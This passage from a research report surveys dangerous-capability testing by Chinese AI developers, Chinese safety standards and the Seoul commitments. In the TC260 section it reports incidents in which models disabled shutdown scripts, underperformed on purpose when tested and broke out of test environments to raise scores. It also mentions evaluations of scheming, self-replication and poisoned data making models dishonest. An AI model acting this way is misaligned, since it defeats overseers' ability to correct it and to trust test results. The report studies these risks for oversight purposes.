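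Commercial motives also affect which dangers a company measures. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* (2026) describes cybersecurity as a new selling point for Z.ai. The ability to help make biological weapons is not a selling point, so a developer that tests mainly to attract customers will publish hacking scores and leave biology out, as Mistral did with Large 4.

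### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai eventually changed a release because of a model's hacking ability, the clearest case of a Chinese developer responding this way to a dangerous capability. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

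Z.ai set the length of the delay before the safety tests were complete and has since released the weights. The model card doesn't include the test results, so outsiders can't tell whether the company found anything that might have justified a longer delay. Z.ai acknowledged that it can't control how people modify or use the model after release.

Two weeks of early access could still help defenders, because partners can find and fix flaws before attackers get the same tool. Z.ai reported that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 that it classed as high or critical. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, had already used an earlier model, GLM-5.2, to investigate a breach after American models refused to help. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), from the education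 company DeepLearning.AI, concludes that the release lent credibility to both sides of the debate over open weights.

Accounts differ on whether Z.ai set out to make GLM-5.3 good at hacking. KrASIA reports that the model wasn't trained as a dedicated cybersecurity model, and Z.ai writes that the ability grew "faster than we expected" as the company scaled up training. Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks. Both could be true if those tasks were a small part of a much broader training programme. If the size of the improvement did surprise Z.ai, that is a strong argument for testing during training, well before release.

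GLM-5.3 also shows why testing an open-weight model once isn't enough. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had judged probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. Later training alone raised the score on ExploitBench, another test of building attacks, from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Other well-resourced groups could in principle train GLM-5.2's public weights in a similar way, so defenders need to know what further training could add as well as what the released version can do.

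### Moonshot's attempt to limit hacking ability

Two months later, Moonshot chose instead to remove cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, including from the environments where the model learned by trial and error, but kept general coding skills. It then compared the model with a similar version trained without these limits. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that the limited version scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, while the version without limits scored 90.5%.

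Moonshot's filtering slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability but did not reverse it. The filtered model failed about twice as often as the unfiltered one, but it still solved four-fifths of the tasks and outperformed its predecessor. Testing both versions is more useful than reporting a single score because the comparison shows roughly how much ability the safeguard removed.

Removing training data should be harder to undo than refusal training once people have the weights, because they would have to teach the model skills it never learned. But K3.1 Pro is still good at programming, so it might not need much training to learn the missing skills. Retraining the model on hacking tasks and measuring how quickly it gains those skills would test this.

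Moonshot's stated aim is not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That is a weak standard for a company behind the leaders. In July, British and American government testers reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was significantly worse at hacking than the strongest models, so it would have met the standard with no limits. Like Reflection AI's threshold for Beam, the standard loosens as rivals improve, but a rival's model could loosen Moonshot's standard even if that model were closed and monitored.

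Several pressures could explain Moonshot's decision. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (2026) reports that the government testers had also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive operations. A week before the K3.1 Pro announcement, China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. The proposal may have influenced how Moonshot presented the model, but it came too late to affect the choice of training data unless the company knew about it in advance.

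### ByteDance's new department

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao chatbot, has reportedly made AI safety more prominent in the company. Its new AI data and safety department is on the same level as Seed, the unit that develops its models, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026).

Despite the department's name, the work TechNode describes is mostly about data. The department grew out of a team formed in 2023 and handles the sourcing, generation, cleaning and quality of training data. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, experience more relevant to content moderation than to assessing weapons risks. The department could take on dangerous capability testing later, particularly since control over training data would let it remove hazardous material. So far, though,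 TechNode's report documents only a reorganisation.

| Developer | Published testing | Safeguard or release decision | Reported or promised, without results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Unsafe output from R1 | Filters on its own service; measures against reward hacking | A private evaluation of frontier risks |
| Alibaba | No dangerous capability test of Qwen 3.5 Max by June 2026 | Response to an incident with an AI agent | None known |
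| Z.ai | Hacking benchmarks, without a risk assessment | Two-week delay and restricted early access for GLM-5.3 | Safety tests during the delay |
| Moonshot | Hacking ability with and without limits on training data | Removal of cyber-related data | None known |
| ByteDance | No test reported with the new department | None reported with the new department | A department for AI data and safety |

### Compliance, secrecy and scarce computing power

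The Future of Life Institute's reviewers interpreted this record critically, as a sign that Chinese developers treat safety as a legal duty and do little beyond it. They called it "complete passivity" to leave existential safety entirely to government guidance. Chinese law requires companies to register algorithms, undergo security assessments before launch and follow rules on what models must refuse. Penalties can include fines of up to 5% of turnover and removal from app stores. But the institute found no binding national rule that explicitly covers frontier risks.

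A more sympathetic interpretation of the same facts is that companies spend their limited staff time on the questions that decide whether they can launch a product. Chinese regulators have mostly asked about harms other than dangerous capabilities. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* says that the Communist Party's definitions of safety make up a substantial part of the internet regulator's tests for models. In one joint test of R1, a state-backed institute and the technology company Ant Group found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). China's first national standards on AI security, from 2025, also concentrated on current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

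Both interpretations fit DeepSeek's tests of R1, and under both, companies would test for catastrophic risks if regulators required it. This may soon be testable, because a state-backed benchmark added loss of control and dangerous misuse in February 2026 (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). Both interpretations fit Z.ai and Moonshot less well. Z.ai limited a release and Moonshot limited a model's training, though no known binding rule required either company to do so.

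Another possible explanation for the lack of published tests is that developers keep their results secret. Chang and Hsiao report that Beijing's caution drives companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. A developer could reasonably fear unwelcome attention from the authorities if it published evidence that its model could help people make bioweapons. If so, the lack of published tests is weaker evidence that Chinese companies don't test than it would be for American companies.

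But publication is clearly possible in China. The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers biological and chemical risks, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research, scheming, self-replication and collusion between models. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. Its analysis covers where a model is deployed, who or what poses the threat, and which abilities would enable the harm. The framework is much closer to the leading American ones than anything known from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

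The laboratory continued its testing, although the 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* focuses on five areas and leaves out biological and chemical risks. The laboratory is an imperfect guide to private companies, because its state backing may give it more freedom to discuss such dangers. It also wrote the underlying framework with Concordia AI, so the most extensive testing by a Chinese laboratory had help from the safety community.

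Lack of computing power is a weaker explanation. In conversations described in a 2026 Lawfare article, almost all the Chinese AI researchers complained that they had too little to train and run models. The shortage could discourage a company from training a separate helpful-only model or running an agent through thousands of long tasks. Yet Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 through all of CyberGym with no time limit, and a set of a few hundred virology questions would use far less computing power. Uplift trials also need computing power, but they mainly require volunteers, biologists and money.

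The missing biology tests also count against the idea that rising capability is enough to make developers test. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had published no such tests for their flagship models by June 2026, although models from all three beat the experts' reference score on dangerous pathogens when Reflection AI tested them. Hacking fits the idea better, because Z.ai took no known precaution over GLM-5's hacking score of 43.2% but delayed GLM-5.3 after it reached 84.5%. Z.ai probably treated the two risks differently because it already measured hacking for commercial reasons and could see the ability growing, but had no such reason to measure how much its models could help someone make a weapon.

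## Chinese industry commitments, standards and state-backed test programmes

Z.ai was the only Chinese developer of leading models to sign the Seoul Commitments in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had also approached other Chinese companies. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a similar pledge in China.

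The pledge is part of a wider domestic system. Companies file their chatbots with the internet regulator, a national standards committee publishes a framework of AI risks, and two state-backed institutes test models. Most of this is voluntary, and the mandatory part has little to do with dangerous capabilities.

### The Alliance commitments

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, led work on a pledge called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the same ministry, announced the pledge.

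Signers of the Chinese pledge promise to red-team their models for severe threats, to be open about the models' capabilities and limits, and to set up internal structures for security. Singer found some wording identical to the Seoul text and concluded that the Alliance had probably drawn on it directly. The Chinese pledge commits signers to more on data and infrastructure security and includes a line on safeguards for open-source projects. But it does not share the Seoul text's focus on red lines, meaning capability thresholds with a promised response, so Chinese signers have promised much less about what they will do if they find a dangerous capability. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government trying to show it welcomed AI.

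The ministry's backing gives the pledge more weight than a purely private one would have. In 2019 and 2020, Alliance working groups produced recommendations and a joint pledge that became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed in 2024 could reasonably have expected binding rules to follow again, but by June 2026 no binding rule on frontier risks had followed.

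*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that companies renewed the commitments in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, and that DeepSeek was missing. A reader disputes this in a comment under the article, saying that the new document was only the Alliance's work plan, which no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original pledge. The reader linked to CAICT's page on the commitments, so the objection deserves some weight, and DeepSeek's absence is poor evidence that it had lost interest.

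The Alliance has since moved on to AI agents. In February 2026, thirteen companies signed its commitments on agent safety, as Concordia AI reports.

### What companies must file

The binding requirements date from 2023, when China adopted its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Before a company opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must assess the service's security and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company must show that the service follows the rules on permitted content, so the assessment covers the product with its safeguards running rather than the model's underlying abilities.

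In an interview that ChinAI summarises, Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, confirmed that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming. It depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

Lawmakers have since added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, according to AI Safety in China. Some legal scholars want to go much further. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed letting the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or deployment of AI systems that pose extreme risks. His proposal would first need a comprehensive AI law. The government announced plans for one in 2023 but has been vague about it since.

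### TC260's framework, versions 2.0 and 3.0

National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) drafts China's main standards on AI safety. It has published an edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the regulator's guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes these updates as the way the regulator keeps its influence over AI policy.

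Version 2.0 of the framework came out in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that it covers the misuse of AI for CBRN weapons alongside the Communist Party's usual concern with "information content risks". TC260 also added principles for grading risks by severity. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) says that the framework addresses both weapons misuse and loss of control, and that it calls for agreed guidelines on catastrophic risks.

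TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific about loss of control. TC260 made preventing it one of five governing principles, and in the preface it raises the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves faster than people can foresee or control. It also describes reported incidents in which models:

- rewrote or disabled a shutdown script so that they could keep working;
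- performed worse on purpose after recognising a test;
- broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on the validity of safety testing. Meta and Apollo Research had examined the same problem in Muse Spark a few months earlier.

The new version also has a section on cyberattacks. TC260 warns that people with little skill can now launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that an agent with a legitimate task might attack a system that blocks its progress without being told to. It acknowledges that users of open-source models can remove the safeguards, and that the developer cannot fix every copy.

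TC260's grading method fits dangerous capability testing less well. It grades risks by where people use the AI, how intelligent the AI is and how widely people use it. Only the intelligence criterion is close to a capability threshold. An open-weight model that excelled at virology could still get a low grade if it had few users, even though one attacker would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

None of this is compulsory. In a state television interview republished in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called version 3.0 guidance rather than mandatory law. But he also called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company, and argued that companies that follow it will gain more trust from customers. A developer might therefore treat the framework as partly binding, particularly if it expects the regulator to review its next product.

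In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, an official at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, describes a system in which companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results and regulators would carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at one of the regulator's technical centres, says in the same report that China still lacks regular professional checks for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Checking guardrails could help against misuse, but none of these checks would measure what a model can do once someone has bypassed its guardrails.

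So far, TC260 has done much more to name catastrophic risks than to write standards for testing them. Its drafting priorities for 2026 include agent safety, guardrails, data protection and the grading of applications, but have no separate item for CBRN misuse or loss of control.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's green, yellow and red zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, with a first set of test results. The framework's red lines are outcomes that nobody should accept, and its yellow lines are concrete threat scenarios that could lead to those outcomes.

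The two lines create green, yellow and red zones. A developer can release a green model normally and keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. For a red model, the developer should suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk enough. This is close to the "if-then" commitments of the leading American companies, but the laboratory applied its zones to other developers' models. It has no power to hold those models back, so a red rating would only be a warning.

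The laboratory tested 18 models for the 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The tests included hacking challenges, questions about faulty laboratory protocols, checks for deliberate underperformance, and trials in which an agent tried to copy itself to another machine. No model reached a red zone.

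| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hacking | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between agents | No zone given |

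The absence of red ratings is less reassuring because the laboratory left out several of the strongest models then on sale. It tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 but not Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stricter safeguards two months earlier. It also tested OpenAI's o4-mini rather than o3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For most of the models, the laboratory could not show that biological risk was in the green zone. It wrote that a firmer answer would take detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment.

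The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory's next report, has no new biological or chemical tests, so it does not settle the question either. The choice of models improved, however. Eight of the 13 models came from six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax and Tencent, and the others included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The laboratory more than doubled its hacking benchmark, PACEbench, to 32 simulated environments. In the original version, according to AI Safety in China, seven models could exploit some single flaws but did badly on networks of several machines, and none got past a real defence such as a web application firewall. For the update, the laboratory also ran models on the Cybench puzzles. The models solved easy and medium puzzles but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering,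 and they rarely recovered from a mistake. Models have probably improved since then. The laboratory tested Z.ai's GLM-4.7, and within seven months Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3, the model whose hacking ability led it to delay releasing the weights.

Other experiments in the update concern loss of control. When just 1% to 5% of a model's training data was flawed, the model became dishonest in unrelated areas. Agents that built up their own memories and tools sometimes adopted unsafe shortcuts, and reminding them about safety gave only superficial protection. The laboratory's countermeasure against manipulation was more successful, reducing the shift in opinions by up to 62% without making the models less capable.

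However detailed, these reports are not evidence that Chinese developers test, because the developers did not run them.

### CAICT's risk ratings

CAICT launched an AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and has worked with the Alliance to bring in companies. The first version was broad and covered whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. Later published updates were narrower. In early 2025, CAICT reported results only on hallucinations (false statements that models make up), according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

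CAICT's test of 15 open-source coding models that July was closer to dangerous capability testing. Nine of the models were Alibaba's, four were Z.ai's and two were DeepSeek's. CAICT had them write code from instructions, rewrite existing code and explain code, and checked whether they made ordinary errors or helped with attacks. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

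In tests where the models wrote code from instructions, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to get around their safeguards, and resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

CAICT's headline figures do not separate a model's ability to do a task from its tendency to comply with the request, so they are better evidence of weak safeguards than of the upper limit of the models' abilities.

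CAICT named the three companies but withheld most of the results for individual models, so customers can't tell which two were high risk. Developers also face little public pressure to fix problems that nobody can trace to their models. At least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been rated medium or high risk, because eleven models got those ratings and DeepSeek and Z.ai had only six in the test between them.

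CAICT published the full ratings in a 58-page report in November 2025. It treats loss of control as a "medium-low priority", very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommends long-term monitoring. The report does not discuss CBRN misuse, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the danger. CAICT also observes that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

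In February 2026, CAICT announced AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which adds tests for deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Its first results that year covered agents that run on people's own devices, and the tests CAICT scheduled for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new topics. Registration is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part. CAICT issues certificates after testing.

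| Part of the system | Force | CBRN misuse and loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Security filings under the 2023 rules | Binding | No explicit requirement to test for either |
| Alliance commitments | Voluntary | Red-teaming for severe threats |
| TC260's framework | Recommended, though regulators can use it as a yardstick | CBRN misuse in version 2.0; loss of control in 2.0 and 3.0 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework | Voluntary | Biological and chemical misuse; loss of control |
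| CAICT's Benchmark 2.0 | Voluntary registration | Misuse in dangerous fields; loss of control |

### Is the Chinese route separate?

Much of this system's content seems to come from the international AI safety community, so the system is not strong evidence that concern about dangerous capabilities spreads by itself. The Alliance commitments resemble the Seoul text too closely for coincidence, and Concordia AI, which belongs to the safety community, co-wrote the Shanghai framework. The laboratory ran some of its tests with Inspect, free software from UK AISI. It also tested for sandbagging, scheming and self-replication, which are concerns of the safety community that nothing in Chinese content regulation would have led it to test for. Elmgren and colleagues cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that the laboratory's methods and choice of risks had moved closer to British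 and American practice.

Chinese branding can hide these links, so a commitment's Chinese name is weak evidence that the idea began in China. Singer describes a pattern in which China launches its own version of an international idea, in the Party's language, before or while it joins the original. For example, China announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023.

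Official bodies also have links to the AI safety community. In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The regulator organises the annual World Internet Conference, where a 2025 report led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned of CBRN misuse and loss of control. A CAICT governance report, partly written by staff of the industry and public security ministries, also drew on German and American research, as ChinAI noted.

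The regulatory system, however, is clearly Chinese. It grew out of the state's control of online content, and companies filed their products with the internet regulator long before TC260 wrote about bioweapons. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals remain central to its idea of AI safety, and that some of what it counts as safe would be unsafe by the standards of freer societies. On that view, people can share the phrase "AI safety" and still disagree about what it means. Zhou's vice-chairs on the TC260 working group come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state security evaluation centre. These bodies' concern about hacking did not depend on the AI safety community.

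Domestic events have also shaped the standards. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread rapidly through China in early 2026, the industry ministry's vulnerability database, the cyber emergency centre and the Ministry of State Security issued warnings. TC260 drafted a guide to using OpenClaw safely. Version 3.0 of its framework, which followed six months later, has a separate appendix on managing the risks of agents.

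The language on loss of control also has Xi Jinping's backing. In July 2026, he told China's largest AI conference that the country must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his call for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse. Two months later, TC260 repeated that list almost word for word in its principle on loss of control. Xi's speech was therefore almost certainly the immediate source of TC260's passage, though his advisers may have taken the underlying idea from international debate.

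China's testing route is separate from the AI safety community in who holds power over companies, but much less so in its experts' concerns and testing methods. Zhou's working group could bring the two closer by writing CBRN misuse and loss of control into the national standards that companies follow. Concordia AI considers the group's revision of TC260's list of planned standards the next development to watch.

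## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Most of them had few ties to the AI safety community, so their later actions help show whether a joint pledge can spread dangerous capability testing beyond that community.

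### From Bletchley to Seoul

The commitments include the practices that leading American companies promised the White House in July 2023, such as red-teaming, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. They also include the idea of a safety framework, which METR proposed and Anthropic first put into practice that September.

The British government brought the two together while preparing for its AI summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* records that the technology secretary asked leading developers in September 2023 to publish their safety policies, and that they did so on 27 October. The same day, the government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of nine practices, six of which came from the White House pledges. The first practice, "responsible capability scaling", meant setting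 risk thresholds and matching safeguards in advance and preparing to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Its name and steps closely resemble those of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was then a month old.

In October 2023 the UK government stressed that it was not requiring any of these practices, but seven months later sixteen companies promised to adopt most of them. The government's press release announcing the pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, doesn't name the people who drafted the text, so the wording is the best evidence of who influenced it. The parts about thresholds follow capability scaling, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, traces them to the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A separate paragraph on current best practice repeats the eight White House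 pledges almost item by item.

Several people from the safety community endorsed the commitments. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, welcomed the agreement to set "red lines", and Dan Hendrycks commented as xAI's safety adviser. These endorsements don't show that the community wrote the text, but its central idea had come from the community. Even a company that wrote a framework only because its rivals had signed was adopting that idea, so the community's influence is hard to separate from imitation of rivals.

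### What the signers promised

The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has eight numbered commitments. The first four matter most for testing:

1. Signers assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider results from outside evaluators and governments, again as appropriate.
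2. They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards, explain how they chose them, and give examples. It should be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold.
3. They explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds.
4. They set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, they will not develop or deploy the model at all.

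The other four cover improving these methods, assigning staff and resources, informing the public, and explaining what part outsiders play.

The text has three gaps that help explain the uneven results. First, the numbered commitments don't name specific dangers, although the White House pledges had mentioned CBRN weapons, hacking and autonomous systems. Each company could therefore decide what counted as severe. In his statement at the signing, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, praised the growing attention to misinformation, data security and bias, and argued for prioritising the risks "most likely to create problems". Cohere's framework, which emphasises insecure code and discrimination, largely matches those priorities.

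No signer explicitly promised to publish the results of dangerous capability tests. Signers promised to be transparent about how they carried out the commitments, except where this would reveal sensitive commercial information or increase risk.

The third gap is the definition of frontier AI, which covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company behind the leaders could argue that it had no frontier models to assess. This is a weaker excuse for not publishing a framework, because the governments announced that each company would publish one.

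### Twenty signers and twelve frameworks

MLex (2025) reported that four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened: NVIDIA, the American coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. That brought the total to twenty.

| Signatory | Signed | First framework | Known results of dangerous capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | September 2023 | Yes |
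| OpenAI | May 2024 | December 2023 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | May 2024, before the summit | Yes |
| Naver | May 2024 | 2024 | None known |
| Magic | February 2025 | 2024 | None known |
| Meta | May 2024 | 3 February 2025 | Yes |
| G42 | May 2024 | February 2025 | None known |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | February 2025 | None known |
| Amazon | May 2024 | February 2025 | Yes |
| xAI | May 2024 | February 2025 as a draft, August 2025 in full | Yes |
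| Cohere | May 2024 | By March 2025 | None known |
| NVIDIA | February 2025 | By March 2025 | None known |
| Mistral | May 2024 | None | Hacking scores, without a risk assessment |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | May 2024 | None | Hacking scores, without a risk assessment |
| IBM | May 2024 | None; a summary of its existing AI governance | None known |
| Samsung | May 2024 | None; a framework for AI on its devices | None known |
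| Inflection AI | May 2024 | None | None known |
| Technology Innovation Institute (Abu Dhabi) | May 2024 | None | None known |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | None | None known |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | None | None known |

Twelve of the twenty signers, or 60%, have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* excludes IBM's and Samsung's documents because neither is a framework for severe risks from advanced models. Counting them would raise the share to 70%.

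This count may be out of date for some companies. Mistral and Z.ai were last checked in 2026, but the last known check of the other companies without a framework was METR's in December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found no frameworks from the three Chinese signers.

Nine of the 20 companies (45%) had a finished framework by the Paris deadline, or ten (50%) if xAI's draft is counted. Cohere and NVIDIA had published frameworks by March, but it is unclear whether they met the deadline. If both did, the total would be 12 (60%), including xAI.

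Critics at the time were harsher because they also judged the content. The Midas Project (2025), a technology watchdog, graded the original sixteen signers nine days after the deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

### The rush before Paris

The publication dates are the strongest evidence that the pledge changed what companies did. Five companies published frameworks in the seventeen months from September 2023 to January 2025. Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which published a draft, did so in the days before the Paris summit. Cohere and NVIDIA followed no later than March. None of the eight remaining signers had published a framework by December 2025.

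A shared deadline easily explains this pattern. Rising capability can't, because these companies' models differed greatly in ability in February 2025 and would not all have become dangerous enough to need a policy in the same fortnight. Hiring from the safety community doesn't explain it either, unless several companies happened to hire at the same time.

Companies that didn't sign provide a rough comparison. All twelve companies on METR's December 2025 list had signed. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, and neither had a framework by June 2026. However, Magic published its policy before it signed, so a company could adopt a framework without first making the commitments. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published a framework without signing, and Reflection AI tested Beam for biological risk although it isn't among the twenty signers.

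### Were the signers willing anyway?

The main objection is that companies signed the pledge if they already meant to write a framework and stayed away if they didn't want one. Three signers had frameworks before Seoul, and Magic had one before it joined, so the pledge can't have caused those four frameworks. The organisers had also approached other Chinese companies, which did not sign, so the comparison with DeepSeek and Alibaba may mostly reflect which companies were willing to sign.

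But self-selection doesn't explain when the frameworks were published. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and xAI signed in May 2024 and published no framework for more than eight months. If they had planned to write frameworks regardless of the commitments, some should have appeared in the summer or autumn. The eight signers without frameworks also show that a company could be willing to sign but not to publish. MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the summit and had published no framework by the end of the year.

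Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could plausibly have published their frameworks eventually even without the deadline. Microsoft and Amazon were used to writing risk policies, and Meta had already run uplift trials. This is less plausible for G42, which needed SaferAI's help to write its framework.

Signers also got help between the Seoul and Paris summits. In November 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that works on risks from advanced AI, held an invitation-only conference near San Francisco for about 100 people. According to the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, signers could present their draft frameworks for feedback, and the organisers asked what would help companies that had not yet written one. METR also offered to support developers. The pledge gave companies a reason to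 seek advice, and the safety community supplied much of it. The pledge or the advice alone would probably have led to fewer frameworks.

### Law on the horizon

Companies could also see binding rules coming. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), which appeared a month before the Paris summit, notes that the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice already required signatories to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework" and make it available to the AI Office. A company that wrote a framework for the summit could expect to reuse much of it to meet the Code's requirement.

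That probably made the promise easier to keep, but it doesn't explain why companies published in February. The EU's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025, and the draft Code called for companies to give their frameworks to a regulator rather than the public. Companies that write for a legal deadline tend to publish close to it. xAI, for example, revised its framework two days before California's SB 53 took effect. Exposure to EU law also doesn't predict which companies published, since Meta did and Mistral did not.

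The Paris hosts probably did not apply much pressure themselves. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the event as a marked shift away from safety and towards AI adoption. Companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty beyond bad publicity. This may be why companies stopped publishing frameworks after the summit.

### Publishing a policy and running the tests

Far fewer signers have published test results than policies. Six of the twenty, or 30%, are known to have published dangerous capability results as part of a risk assessment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Amazon. Counting Mistral and Z.ai, which have published hacking scores to promote their models, would raise the share to 40%. Six is a minimum, since Microsoft has promised to publish its evaluations separately and others may have released results that drew little attention.

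Only half of the twelve companies with frameworks have known test results, and the two companies with hacking scores have no framework. Whether a company has a framework is therefore a poor guide to whether it tests for dangerous capabilities.

Amazon is the best example of the pledge leading to tests, since it evaluated Nova Premier under the framework it had published for the Paris summit. Meta's Llama 3 trials came before its framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had developed the practice before the pledge, so it can't have prompted their testing.

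Many of the policies would also be hard to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and found their promises too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. The median policy scored about 18%, while a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54%. The low scores partly reflect a demanding scale, but it is fair to compare the companies with this combined score because at least one of them already follows each practice.

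### The promise to stop

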